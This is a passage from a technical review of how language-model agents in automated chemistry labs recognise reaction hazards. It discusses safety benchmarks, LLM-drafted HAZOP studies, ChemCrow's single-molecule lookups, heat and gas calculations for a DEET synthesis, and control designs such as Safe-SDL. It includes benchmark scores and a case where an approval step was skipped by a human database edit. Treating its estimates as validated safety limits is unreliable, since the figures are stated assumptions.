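The most relevant result comes from a closer comparison of two models on high-risk tasks. In some tasks, the instruction broke a safety rule and the model should have refused. In others, the instruction was acceptable but something in the surroundings was wrong, such as broken glass or an unsealed reagent, and the model should have stopped and raised an alert. GPT-4o refused 88% of the bad instructions but stopped and raised an alert in only 43% of the tasks with abnormal surroundings. Claude 4 Sonnet's rates were 83% and 54%. Both models did much better when the danger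 was in the request than when it came from the circumstances, as most procedure hazards do.

However, some of this is due to the models' poor visual perception. Sun and colleagues found that the models paid little attention to transparent glassware. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models often miss hazards in raw images, but do better if they first describe the scene in a structured form. With that step, a Qwen3 model's F1 score, which penalises both missed hazards and false alarms, rose from 0.68 to 0.78. An agent that receives its procedure as text doesn't have to identify glassware in a photograph, so it might score much higher on the same hazards.

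LABSHIELD contains little reaction chemistry. Hazardous reactions are one of its 14 unsafe factors, and reactivity is one of its 12 hazard patterns. In one published task that involves heat, the robot has to weigh 2 g of sodium hydroxide, dissolve it in "a small amount of water" and then dilute the solution to 250 mL. Dissolving that much releases about 2.2 kJ, enough to warm 250 mL of water by about 2 °C or 10 mL by roughly 45 °C. The experts' analysis mentions chemical exposure and spills but not heat. If a model's output included a question about how much water to use, it would raise an issue missing from the reference answer.

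Two other published examples seem to have swapped answers. The answer for shaking an old bottle of picric acid, which can explode, is to do it slowly and carefully. The answer for taking a measuring cylinder off a rack is to refuse. This may be only a mistake in preparing the figures, and the human score of 87.3 suggests that most of the answers are sound. But if the dataset contains many such errors, they would lower the scores of the best models most.

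Sun and colleagues also removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and safety performance fell substantially. Every benchmark described here makes clear to the model that safety is the subject. A chemist who asks an agent for a synthesis usually doesn't mention safety, so these scores may overstate how often a model would raise a hazard in ordinary use.

### Automated hazard studies

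A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes closer to testing procedure hazards. Engineers take a plant's piping diagram and ask what would happen if each part departed from its design, for example with too little flow or too much pressure. For each deviation they record causes, consequences and safeguards. Several of the accidents in earlier sections began with such a deviation, like the cooling failure at T2.

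In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. All four produced worksheets dozens of pages long that scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

The gap between those figures suggests that text similarity is an unreliable way to judge such output. "Loss of cooling raises the reactor temperature" and "loss of cooling lowers the reactor temperature" differ by one word and would score as very similar under most text-comparison methods. Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the top of the validity range, about 13 of those would be valid and 21 invalid. The safeguards were also mostly procedural, so they relied on people following instructions,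 as did the two-person check at AB Specialty Silicones.

This study tests reasoning about deviations far more directly than the laboratory benchmarks do. It is less informative about reaction heat, because a piping diagram shows vessels, valves and instruments but doesn't normally show how much energy a mixture can release. It also covers only one diagram, and the models it tested are now well behind the best.

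In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin have the more modest aim of drafting worksheets for experts to correct. Their 2026 workflow generates about 200 rows in 20 minutes. They evaluate the drafts by experts' opinions because few industrial studies are available for comparison. Checking 200 rows at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so the time saved depends heavily on how many rows are right.

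Other tests focus on single chemicals or general advice. *ChEmREF* (2025) covers 1,035 hazardous chemicals and tests how well models could assist emergency crews. It includes eight ways of representing a chemical, six aspects of the response and questions from hazardous-materials exams. GPT-4o did best of the six models. Crews need to know what has leaked and how to respond, which is mostly the kind of information a good hazard record already contains. Safety professionals are also asking about a wider role, as in *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Act as Virtual Safety Officers?* (*ACS Chemical Health & Safety*, 2025). A safety officer's job includes training, storage and inspections, so competence at it would not by itself show that a model can recognise a runaway reaction.

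None of these results settles the objection. The older models clearly weren't reliable enough to replace a proper check, but the tests contain too little about combinations, heat and scale to show how well a current model recognises those hazards.

### How a clean lookup could mislead

The objection assumes that the lookup can't make a model worse at recognising hazards. But a model could treat a set of mild records as a completed safety check and stop looking for hazards it would otherwise have noticed.

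ChemCrow's design shows how a language model might miss a reaction hazard. Bran and colleagues instruct the agent to check safety information before going further with a task. The agent stops if it judges the proposed reaction dangerous and otherwise proceeds. But its safety tools check only one molecule at a time. If they return nothing alarming, the agent has followed its instructions, and no rule requires it to consider the reaction separately.

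The format of ChemCrow's summary could also make reaction hazards easier to overlook. The summary has fixed headings, and its gap-filling rule means that none of them need be empty, so it looks like a finished assessment. When the model later writes its own safety notes, the easiest option is to repeat the summary's advice, such as wearing goggles and keeping the solvent away from flames. A chemist who sees sensible advice in those notes may not ask about the reaction.

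This account is an inference. The drop in LabSafety Bench scores with plain retrieval is consistent with it, but the added passages could equally well have lowered scores by distracting the models, and they were not clean hazard records. The review team at Rohm and Haas is a human precedent, having approved the mixing tank after reading the two data sheets, but that case doesn't show whether the team would have asked for a test without them.

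Lookups could also make a model more careful. A record that lists a reagent as a strong oxidiser may prompt the model to check what else is in the flask. Simply calling a safety tool may also draw its attention to safety in a task that was otherwise about yield. On balance, alarming records probably make a model more careful and mild ones make it less so. Mild records are the greater concern, because nothing in the records for baking soda and citric acid suggests that mixing them in a sealed vial could burst it.

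### An experiment with matched ingredients

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write pairs of procedures that use the same ingredients but differ in danger. In one pair, bicarbonate and citric acid would react in an open beaker in one procedure and in a sealed vial in the other. In another pair, a reactant would be added over two hours in one procedure and all at once in the other. Before the test, experts would use calculations or calorimetry data to decide which procedure in each pair is acceptable. Nobody would have to carry out the dangerous procedures, since the models would only read them.

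Each model would see each procedure on its own, in a fresh session, under several conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives with the procedure | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | Nothing | How well the model judges procedures unaided |
| Lookup | The hazard record of every ingredient | The total effect of the records |
| Neutral text | Equally long text on the same chemicals' history and uses | How much of the effect is distraction |
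| Labelled lookup | The same records, with a note that each covers one chemical alone | Whether a simple warning removes the effect |

The main measure would be the share of pairs in which the model approves the safe procedure and stops the dangerous one. A check that considers only the ingredients approves both procedures with the same probability, p, so it gets the whole pair right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25% however the check is tuned. A model that scores clearly above 25% must be using something in the procedure besides the ingredient list.

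The researchers would also need to report approvals of safe and dangerous procedures separately. If the records made a model approve fewer of both, it would have become more cautious without becoming any better at telling them apart. If the records give false reassurance, the model should approve more dangerous procedures with mild records than with no lookup or with neutral text. If neutral text increases those approvals as much as the records do, distraction is the better explanation.

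Most pairs should be new, with quantities that the model has to work through, because textbooks already give the answer for familiar cases such as diluting sulfuric acid. At least half the pairs should have mild records. The prompt should ask for something routine, such as preparing the steps for a robot, because asking whether a procedure is safe hints that it might not be. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of dangerous procedures stopped would take about 200 dangerous procedures in each condition by the usual statistical standards, or fewer if the analysis compares each procedure with itself across conditions.

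If a current model got nearly every pair right in all four conditions, the objection would largely succeed for hazards that a reader can work out from the written procedure. Developers could then let the model judge the procedure and use lookups only to supply data. If the model did well without records but worse with mild ones, the easiest remedy would be to have it assess the procedure before it receives any records, and to keep that assessment separate from the lookup results.

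## Checking a whole procedure

A procedure-level check is a safety check that considers the whole procedure: materials, amounts, order, rates, temperatures, vessel and waste. A language model, a program or a chemist may do the check, and looking up the hazards of each substance is only one step.

1. List every material that will be present, including solvents, the quench (whatever stops the reaction), rinses, the vessel itself and anything already in the waste bottle.
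2. Look up each material.
3. Screen every pair that could meet.
4. List the expected intermediates, by-products and gases.
5. Estimate the reaction heat and the highest temperature the mixture could reach if cooling failed.
6. Compare that temperature with the solvent's boiling point and with the temperature at which anything in the mixture decomposes.
7. Compare the scale with earlier runs.
8. Mark everything that is still unknown.
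9. Decide whether to go ahead, measure something first or refer the procedure to a chemist.

An agent may have to repeat steps in this list, because it has to look up each by-product it finds and pair it with everything else. A language model can draft the lists of materials and by-products, and ordinary programs can do the lookups and the arithmetic. The agent can also search for past accidents involving each pair. OSHA recommends *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, which covers more than 5,000 elements and compounds and has further entries on combinations of two or more.

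### A form that chemists have used since 2016

Chemists at the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, already do most of this on a form. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A researcher writes out the balanced equation with any side reactions and by-products, then the conditions, purification, waste and equipment. The researcher also reads the safety data sheet for every chemical. In another table, they list what could go wrong, how to prevent it and what to do if it happens anyway.

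The form's "triggers for reevaluation" are the part most useful to a lab agent. The researcher and a supervisor agree on limits for each condition. In one example, these are 150 to 250 °C, ten minutes to three hours, and 0.5 to 2.0 g of sodium borohydride. The researcher can work independently within the limits, but must stop for a new hazard assessment before going outside them, substituting a chemical or changing the size of the equipment. A program could enforce the same rule by comparing each planned value with its limits before a robot starts.

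Any substitution should trigger a separate check because chemicals that do the same job can behave very differently. Lithium aluminium hydride and sodium borohydride are both common reducing agents, but lithium aluminium hydride is much more reactive, so using it in place of sodium borohydride could cause a violent reaction. Quantity limits matter for gas as well as heat. Sodium borohydride can release four molecules of hydrogen for each unit that reacts with water, so 2.0 g could produce about 5 litres of gas.

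Triggers address a failure that has injured people. In 2016, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a tank containing hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. According to Mattox and colleagues, the researcher had modified the method, and nobody had assessed the risk, even after a small ignition the day before. Similarly, before the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech, no policy prompted students to seek a professor's advice, according to *Communicating Safety Information 2019* (2022) from DCHAS, the American Chemical Society's safety division.

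Hundreds of researchers have used the Foundry's form, which suggests a check this broad is practical in a busy laboratory. Mattox and colleagues report no accident rates from before and after its introduction, so how much harm the form prevents is unknown.

### ChemCrow's insect repellent

DEET, a common insect repellent, is one of the compounds whose synthesis ChemCrow planned and a laboratory then carried out. The chemistry is routine, so it shows what checking the whole procedure adds when nothing is obviously dangerous. The procedure, which Bran and colleagues give in a supplementary file, starts with 4.1 mmol of diethylamine and 15 mL of the solvent dichloromethane in a 100 mL steel reactor under nitrogen. Then 3.2 mmol of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, an acid chloride, is added in another 3.2 mL of dichloromethane. The mixture is stirred at 25 °C for an hour, then extracted with water and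 more dichloromethane.

The check finds an inconsistent amount before it gets to any hazard. The file lists the diethylamine as "0.3ml, 4.1mmol", but 0.3 mL of diethylamine contains only about 2.9 mmol. Since 4.1 mmol weighs 0.30 g, somebody may have entered a mass as a volume. The calculations that follow use the molar amount, but a robot that dispensed the printed volume would add less amine than acid chloride. Another entry lists 0.4 mL of a 1 M solution as 4 mmol, ten times what it contains. An agent could catch both errors by recalculating every amount.

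The hazard records for the main materials typically contain the following.

| Material | Typical health and fire hazards |
|---|---|
| Diethylamine | Highly flammable; severe burns; harmful if swallowed |
| 3-Methylbenzoyl chloride | Severe skin burns and eye damage |
| Dichloromethane | Suspected of causing cancer |
| DEET | Harmful if swallowed; irritates skin and eyes |

These are good reasons to wear gloves and goggles and work in a fume hood. But none of them concerns the hydrogen chloride the reaction produces, or depends on how much solvent is in the reactor. ChemCrow's automatic checks would cover only DEET.

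A full list has at least ten materials: the four in the table, nitrogen, water, hydrogen chloride, the acetonitrile that dilutes the sample for analysis, the salt that diethylamine forms with hydrogen chloride, and the reactor's stainless steel. Ten materials make 45 pairs. A pair screen should flag the acid chloride with the amine, which is the intended reaction, the acid chloride with water, which releases hydrogen chloride, and hydrogen chloride with the steel, which it corrodes when damp. The procedure doesn't give the rate of addition or the waste bottle's existing contents, so the agent should mark both as unknown.

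### The temperature rise with more and less solvent

Suppose the reaction releases 100 kJ per mole of acid chloride. Then 3.2 mmol releases 320 J. The 18 mL of dichloromethane weighs about 24 g, and each gram takes 1.2 J to warm by one degree, so the adiabatic temperature rise is:

320 J / (24 g × 1.2 J/(g K)) ≈ 11 K

Without an addition rate, the cautious assumption is that all the acid chloride goes in at once. The mixture would then reach 36 °C, just below dichloromethane's boiling point of 40 °C. The real rise would be much smaller, because the reactor absorbs heat too. If the reactor weighs 500 g, warming it by one degree takes about 250 J, nearly nine times as much as warming the liquid.

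Suppose an agent cuts the solvent to 1.8 mL, perhaps to reduce waste or fit the reaction into a vial. The ingredients and their records stay the same, but the formula now gives a rise of 111 K. Accounting for the heat absorbed by the reactants, which make up a quarter of this smaller mixture, lowers the rise to roughly 75 K. The estimated final temperature is still about 100 °C, far above dichloromethane's boiling point of 40 °C. In an open flask, the dichloromethane would stay at 40 °C as it boiled, and about a third of it would evaporate. In a sealed vial, the temperature and pressure would keep rising.

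The 100 kJ is an assumption. Standard heats of formation for a similar reaction, between acetyl chloride and dimethylamine, give about 50 kJ per mole if the hydrogen chloride escapes as a gas, but about 200 kJ if it reacts with a second molecule of amine to form a solid salt. The agent therefore can't estimate the heat without working out where the hydrogen chloride goes.

### Where the hydrogen chloride goes

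Each molecule of acid chloride that reacts with the amine releases one molecule of hydrogen chloride. Diethylamine is a base, so a second molecule of the amine can neutralize the hydrogen chloride. Complete reaction therefore needs either two molecules of amine for each molecule of acid chloride or a separate base. The procedure uses only 1.28 molecules of amine per molecule of acid chloride (4.1 ÷ 3.2) and no other base.

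If the amine captures all the hydrogen chloride, the amine runs out once 2.05 mmol of the acid chloride has reacted. The other 1.15 mmol, or 36%, is still there when the water goes in, and slowly reacts with it to release more hydrogen chloride. Any acid chloride that stays in the dichloromethane ends up in the solvent waste, where it could react with alcohols or amines from other work.

At the other extreme, all the acid chloride reacts and only 0.9 mmol of amine remains to capture 3.2 mmol of hydrogen chloride. The other 2.3 mmol of hydrogen chloride could form up to 56 mL of gas, which would add about 0.7 bar to the pressure in a sealed reactor of this size. The real outcome is probably closer to the first case, because amines capture hydrogen chloride very quickly.

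A steel reactor should withstand 0.7 bar, and another synthesis in the file pressurises one on purpose. But a batch a hundred times larger could release up to 5.6 litres of a corrosive gas. In both cases the water from the extraction ends up acidic, so it should not go into a waste bottle that also receives bleach.

The obvious remedy is to use more than two equivalents of amine (more than two molecules for each molecule of acid chloride), so that all the acid chloride can react and all the hydrogen chloride can form a salt. With the published amounts, the amine runs out early and the temperature rises by about 14 K. With enough amine, at 200 kJ per mole, it would rise by 22 K, from 25 °C to 47 °C, and the solvent would boil. Adding the acid chloride slowly with cooling would deal with the extra heat, but an agent that corrected the amine without repeating the heat calculation would introduce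 the boiling hazard without detecting it.

### Proceed, measure or ask

For the published batch, the agent should ask a chemist to confirm the amount of amine and decide whether leftover acid chloride matters, then proceed. The batch doesn't need a heat measurement first, because 320 J would warm a small cup of water by only a degree or two.

The version with 1.8 mL of solvent should not go ahead as written. A chemist could restore the solvent or add the acid chloride slowly with cooling. The hundredfold batch needs a measurement, because one successful run at 3.2 mmol is weak evidence that a 320 mmol run would be safe.

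An agent that sets limits like the Foundry's must also check them in combination. Suppose a chemist allows 1 to 5 mmol of acid chloride and 10 to 20 mL of solvent. At the midpoints, 3 mmol in 15 mL, the estimated temperature is about 38 °C. At 5 mmol in 10 mL it is about 56 °C, although both values are within their limits. The agent should test the worst combination, because an agent trying to raise output will tend to move towards it.

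### Which calorimeter answers which question

Calorimetry replaces an estimate with a measurement, but no single instrument measures everything. The samples and times below are typical, though they vary between models and laboratories.

| Instrument | Question it answers | Sample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential scanning calorimeter | Does the material decompose when heated, and how much energy does it release? | 1–20 mg | 1–2 hours |
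| Reaction calorimeter | How much heat does the intended reaction release, how fast, and how much reactant accumulates? | 50 mL to 2 L | Half a day to 2 days |
| Accelerating rate calorimeter | How quickly would decomposition run away if no heat escaped, and how much pressure would it produce? | 1–10 g | 1–3 days |
| Isothermal microcalorimeter | Does the material slowly release heat at the temperature of storage or use? | Up to several grams | Days to weeks |
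| Vent-sizing calorimeter | How large a relief device does the vessel need? | 50–100 mL | About a day |

Testing usually starts with differential scanning calorimetry, which is cheap and needs only a small sample. Nobody should put 100 mL of a mixture into a glass reaction calorimeter without some evidence that it won't explode. If the small sample shows no decomposition anywhere near the highest temperature the process could reach, the slower tests may be unnecessary.

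It is still unclear whether the DEET reaction releases closer to 50 or 200 kJ per mole. A reaction calorimeter could measure this, but scanning calorimetry of the finished mixture could not, because most of the heat has already been released by then. A run in a 100 mL reaction calorimeter would use about 17 mmol of acid chloride, over five times as much as the batch itself, so it makes little sense for a single small batch. It would be worthwhile for a hundredfold scale-up, particularly with a gas meter attached to measure any escaping hydrogen chloride.

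A thermometer in the first small batch costs almost nothing, but its reading can mislead. In the steel reactor, a release of 320 J might raise the temperature by only about 1 °C, so the reaction could appear to produce hardly any heat. The agent would need to include the reactor's heat capacity when calculating the heat released.

### What automated laboratories have tested

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a real laboratory test of software that controls what an agent can do to an instrument. Chemists prepared 28 small reactions with different oxidants, and the agent chose the order in which the instrument analysed them. A researcher first approved the instrument method, the wells and the number of injections. Early in the campaign the software blocked 12 requests, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's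 access. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

Those controls held, but the campaign exposed other gaps. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so when the researcher wanted 30 injections instead of 20, the change went straight into the database without the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop. Liu and colleagues also describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical", because they control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent called El Agente Seguro to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

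Their plate shows why a chemical check needs to include the amounts used. One of the oxidants was potassium permanganate, and the solvent was mostly acetonitrile and water, so a pair screen would probably flag a strong oxidiser with an organic liquid. But each well held only 0.2 mL, with 2 micromoles of the starting amine. Even at 500 kJ per mole of amine, the reaction would release only 1 J and warm the well by less than 2 °C.

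*UniLabOS* (2025) describes an open-source operating system for automated laboratories. Before a run, the system can simulate the robot's movements to check for collisions, and it can track volumes to catch transfers that won't fit. In one demonstration, it ran a two-step synthesis that produced 5.3 g of an ester. The steps used a Grignard reagent and an acid chloride, both of which can release a lot of heat when they react. The account of the synthesis covers routing, purification and purity, but reports no test of a thermal limit.

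In another demonstration, dissolved solids in an electrolyser's water rose to 1,965 parts per million, and the UniLabOS controller automatically switched operating mode, which cut the current from 1.5 A to about 0.69 A. This protected a catalyst rather than a person, but it shows that a sensor reading can trigger a protective action. Other work concentrates on physical accidents. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robots, discusses hazards such as spills and dropped vials, and notes that relatively few methods let a robot determine whether it is safe to proceed.

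### What Safe-SDL and similar designs specify

Several proposals go further than these tested systems. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, compares automated laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as self-driving cars, and argues that safety should be a top priority as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. *Safe-SDL* (2026) borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. For a laboratory, it would include limits on temperature and pressure, rules on which chemicals may come into contact, and areas that a robot arm must avoid.

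Safe-SDL sends every command through a fixed sequence. The agent requests a change, and the software reserves the equipment and simulates the whole operation, including the stages between start and finish. The software sends the command to the hardware only if the simulation stays within the limits. Sensors then check the result against the prediction. This sequence would cover most of a procedure-level check, provided the simulation includes the chemistry.

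Safe-SDL's example of such a check is best read as an illustration, not as evidence that the check works. In the example, an agent proposes injecting a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts a rise to 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Safe-SDL calls this a "documented intervention" but doesn't identify the reaction, the amounts or any laboratory record of the event, and it leaves deployment results to future versions.

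Safe-SDL also credits UniLabOS with putting its principles into practice, but the two systems use the abbreviation CRUTD for different things. In Safe-SDL it stands for the steps of the safety sequence (create, read, undergo, test and do), while in UniLabOS it stands for operations for tracking materials (create, read, update, transfer and delete). UniLabOS's demonstrations therefore don't show that Safe-SDL's chemical simulation works.

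The revised plan in the catalyst example might not be safe either. Adding a reactant slowly limits how much unreacted material can build up. But a catalyst isn't used up, so if the reactants are all in the vessel from the start, a small amount of catalyst may be enough to keep them reacting. If cooling then failed, the reaction might keep producing heat even after the feed was stopped. A good simulation would include this effect, but a simple rule favoring slow addition would not.

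*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) draws on Safe-SDL for a system called VERID. VERID is designed to turn vessel capacities, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility charts into limits that a program checks before each run, and to reject combinations that could react dangerously. This would automate the pair screen, but VERID would also need to distinguish intended reactions from accidental ones, because a strict version would block the synthesis of DEET.

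### A formal limit still needs chemical data

Safe-SDL's most ambitious component is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that slows a process as it approaches a limit. For a maximum temperature T_max, a simple version is:

rate of warming ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

T is the current temperature and γ sets how cautious the controller is. As the mixture approaches the limit, the permitted rate falls towards zero. If an agent's command would break the rule, the controller changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy the rule, for example by slowing the feed.

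Suppose the controller is making DEET in a flask with a limit of 35 °C. The mixture is at 30 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute, so it may warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute. Warming the mixture by one degree takes 30 J, so it can absorb up to 15 J a minute. It also loses 25 J a minute to the surroundings, so the reaction may release up to 40 J a minute. With a reaction heat of 100 kJ per mole, the controller can add 0.4 mmol of acid chloride a minute and finish in eight minutes.

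If the true reaction heat is 200 kJ per mole, the same feed releases 80 J a minute and the mixture warms by about 1.8 °C a minute, more than three times the permitted rate. A controller that reads the thermometer could slow the feed, but that works only if the acid chloride reacts as quickly as it arrives, because any that has built up unreacted will keep releasing heat. Safe-SDL states that the method assumes the controls have enough influence over the process.

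The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the model of the reaction, and to the real reaction only as far as the model is accurate. Safe-SDL acknowledges that new reactions may need conservative limits until someone has measured how they behave. Its example of chemical hazard screening is ChemCrow, whose safety tools check one molecule at a time and would not provide the heat of reaction.

It also proposes giving a system more independence, typically after hundreds of successful operations. That record is only modest evidence that a rare accident won't happen, since T2 completed 133 batches at its larger batch size before the reactor exploded. The evidence would be weaker if the first few hundred operations were easier than later ones.

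### What a fuller check costs

A procedure-level check should raise fewer false alarms than a check that flags every hazardous ingredient, because it can use amounts to dismiss some warnings, as with the permanganate wells. But it also applies more tests, and each one could wrongly stop a safe procedure. Safe-SDL lists the false-positive rate, the share of safe operations that a system wrongly flags, among its measures but reports no value for it. Without that value, a laboratory can't estimate how much of its chemists' time the check would take.

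Measurements cause the longest delays. If an automated laboratory ran 50 procedures a day and sent 10% of them for a one-day test in a reaction calorimeter, it would need five calorimeters and people to run them. Approving a range of conditions once and letting the agent work within it would reduce the burden considerably. Liu and colleagues needed only one approval for their campaign, and a single hazard assessment could have covered all 28 wells.

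Missing data may be harder to deal with than delay. The DEET procedure gives amounts, a time and a temperature, but no reaction heat or addition rate. An agent that learns from procedures like it will tend to leave these out too, and current ways of grading generated procedures may do little to correct this. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) describes a scoring scheme that gives "Safety and Modern Practice" 10 points out of 100 and deducts them for outdated and toxic components, so a procedure with a dangerous addition rate might lose few points or none.

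Automated laboratories could collect some of the missing data, since many already record temperatures during a run. A program could roughly estimate reaction heats from those records, given the vessel's heat capacity and a measurement of how quickly it loses heat. The estimates would be least reliable for very small volumes, which lose heat so quickly that even a strongly exothermic reaction may barely change the recorded temperature.
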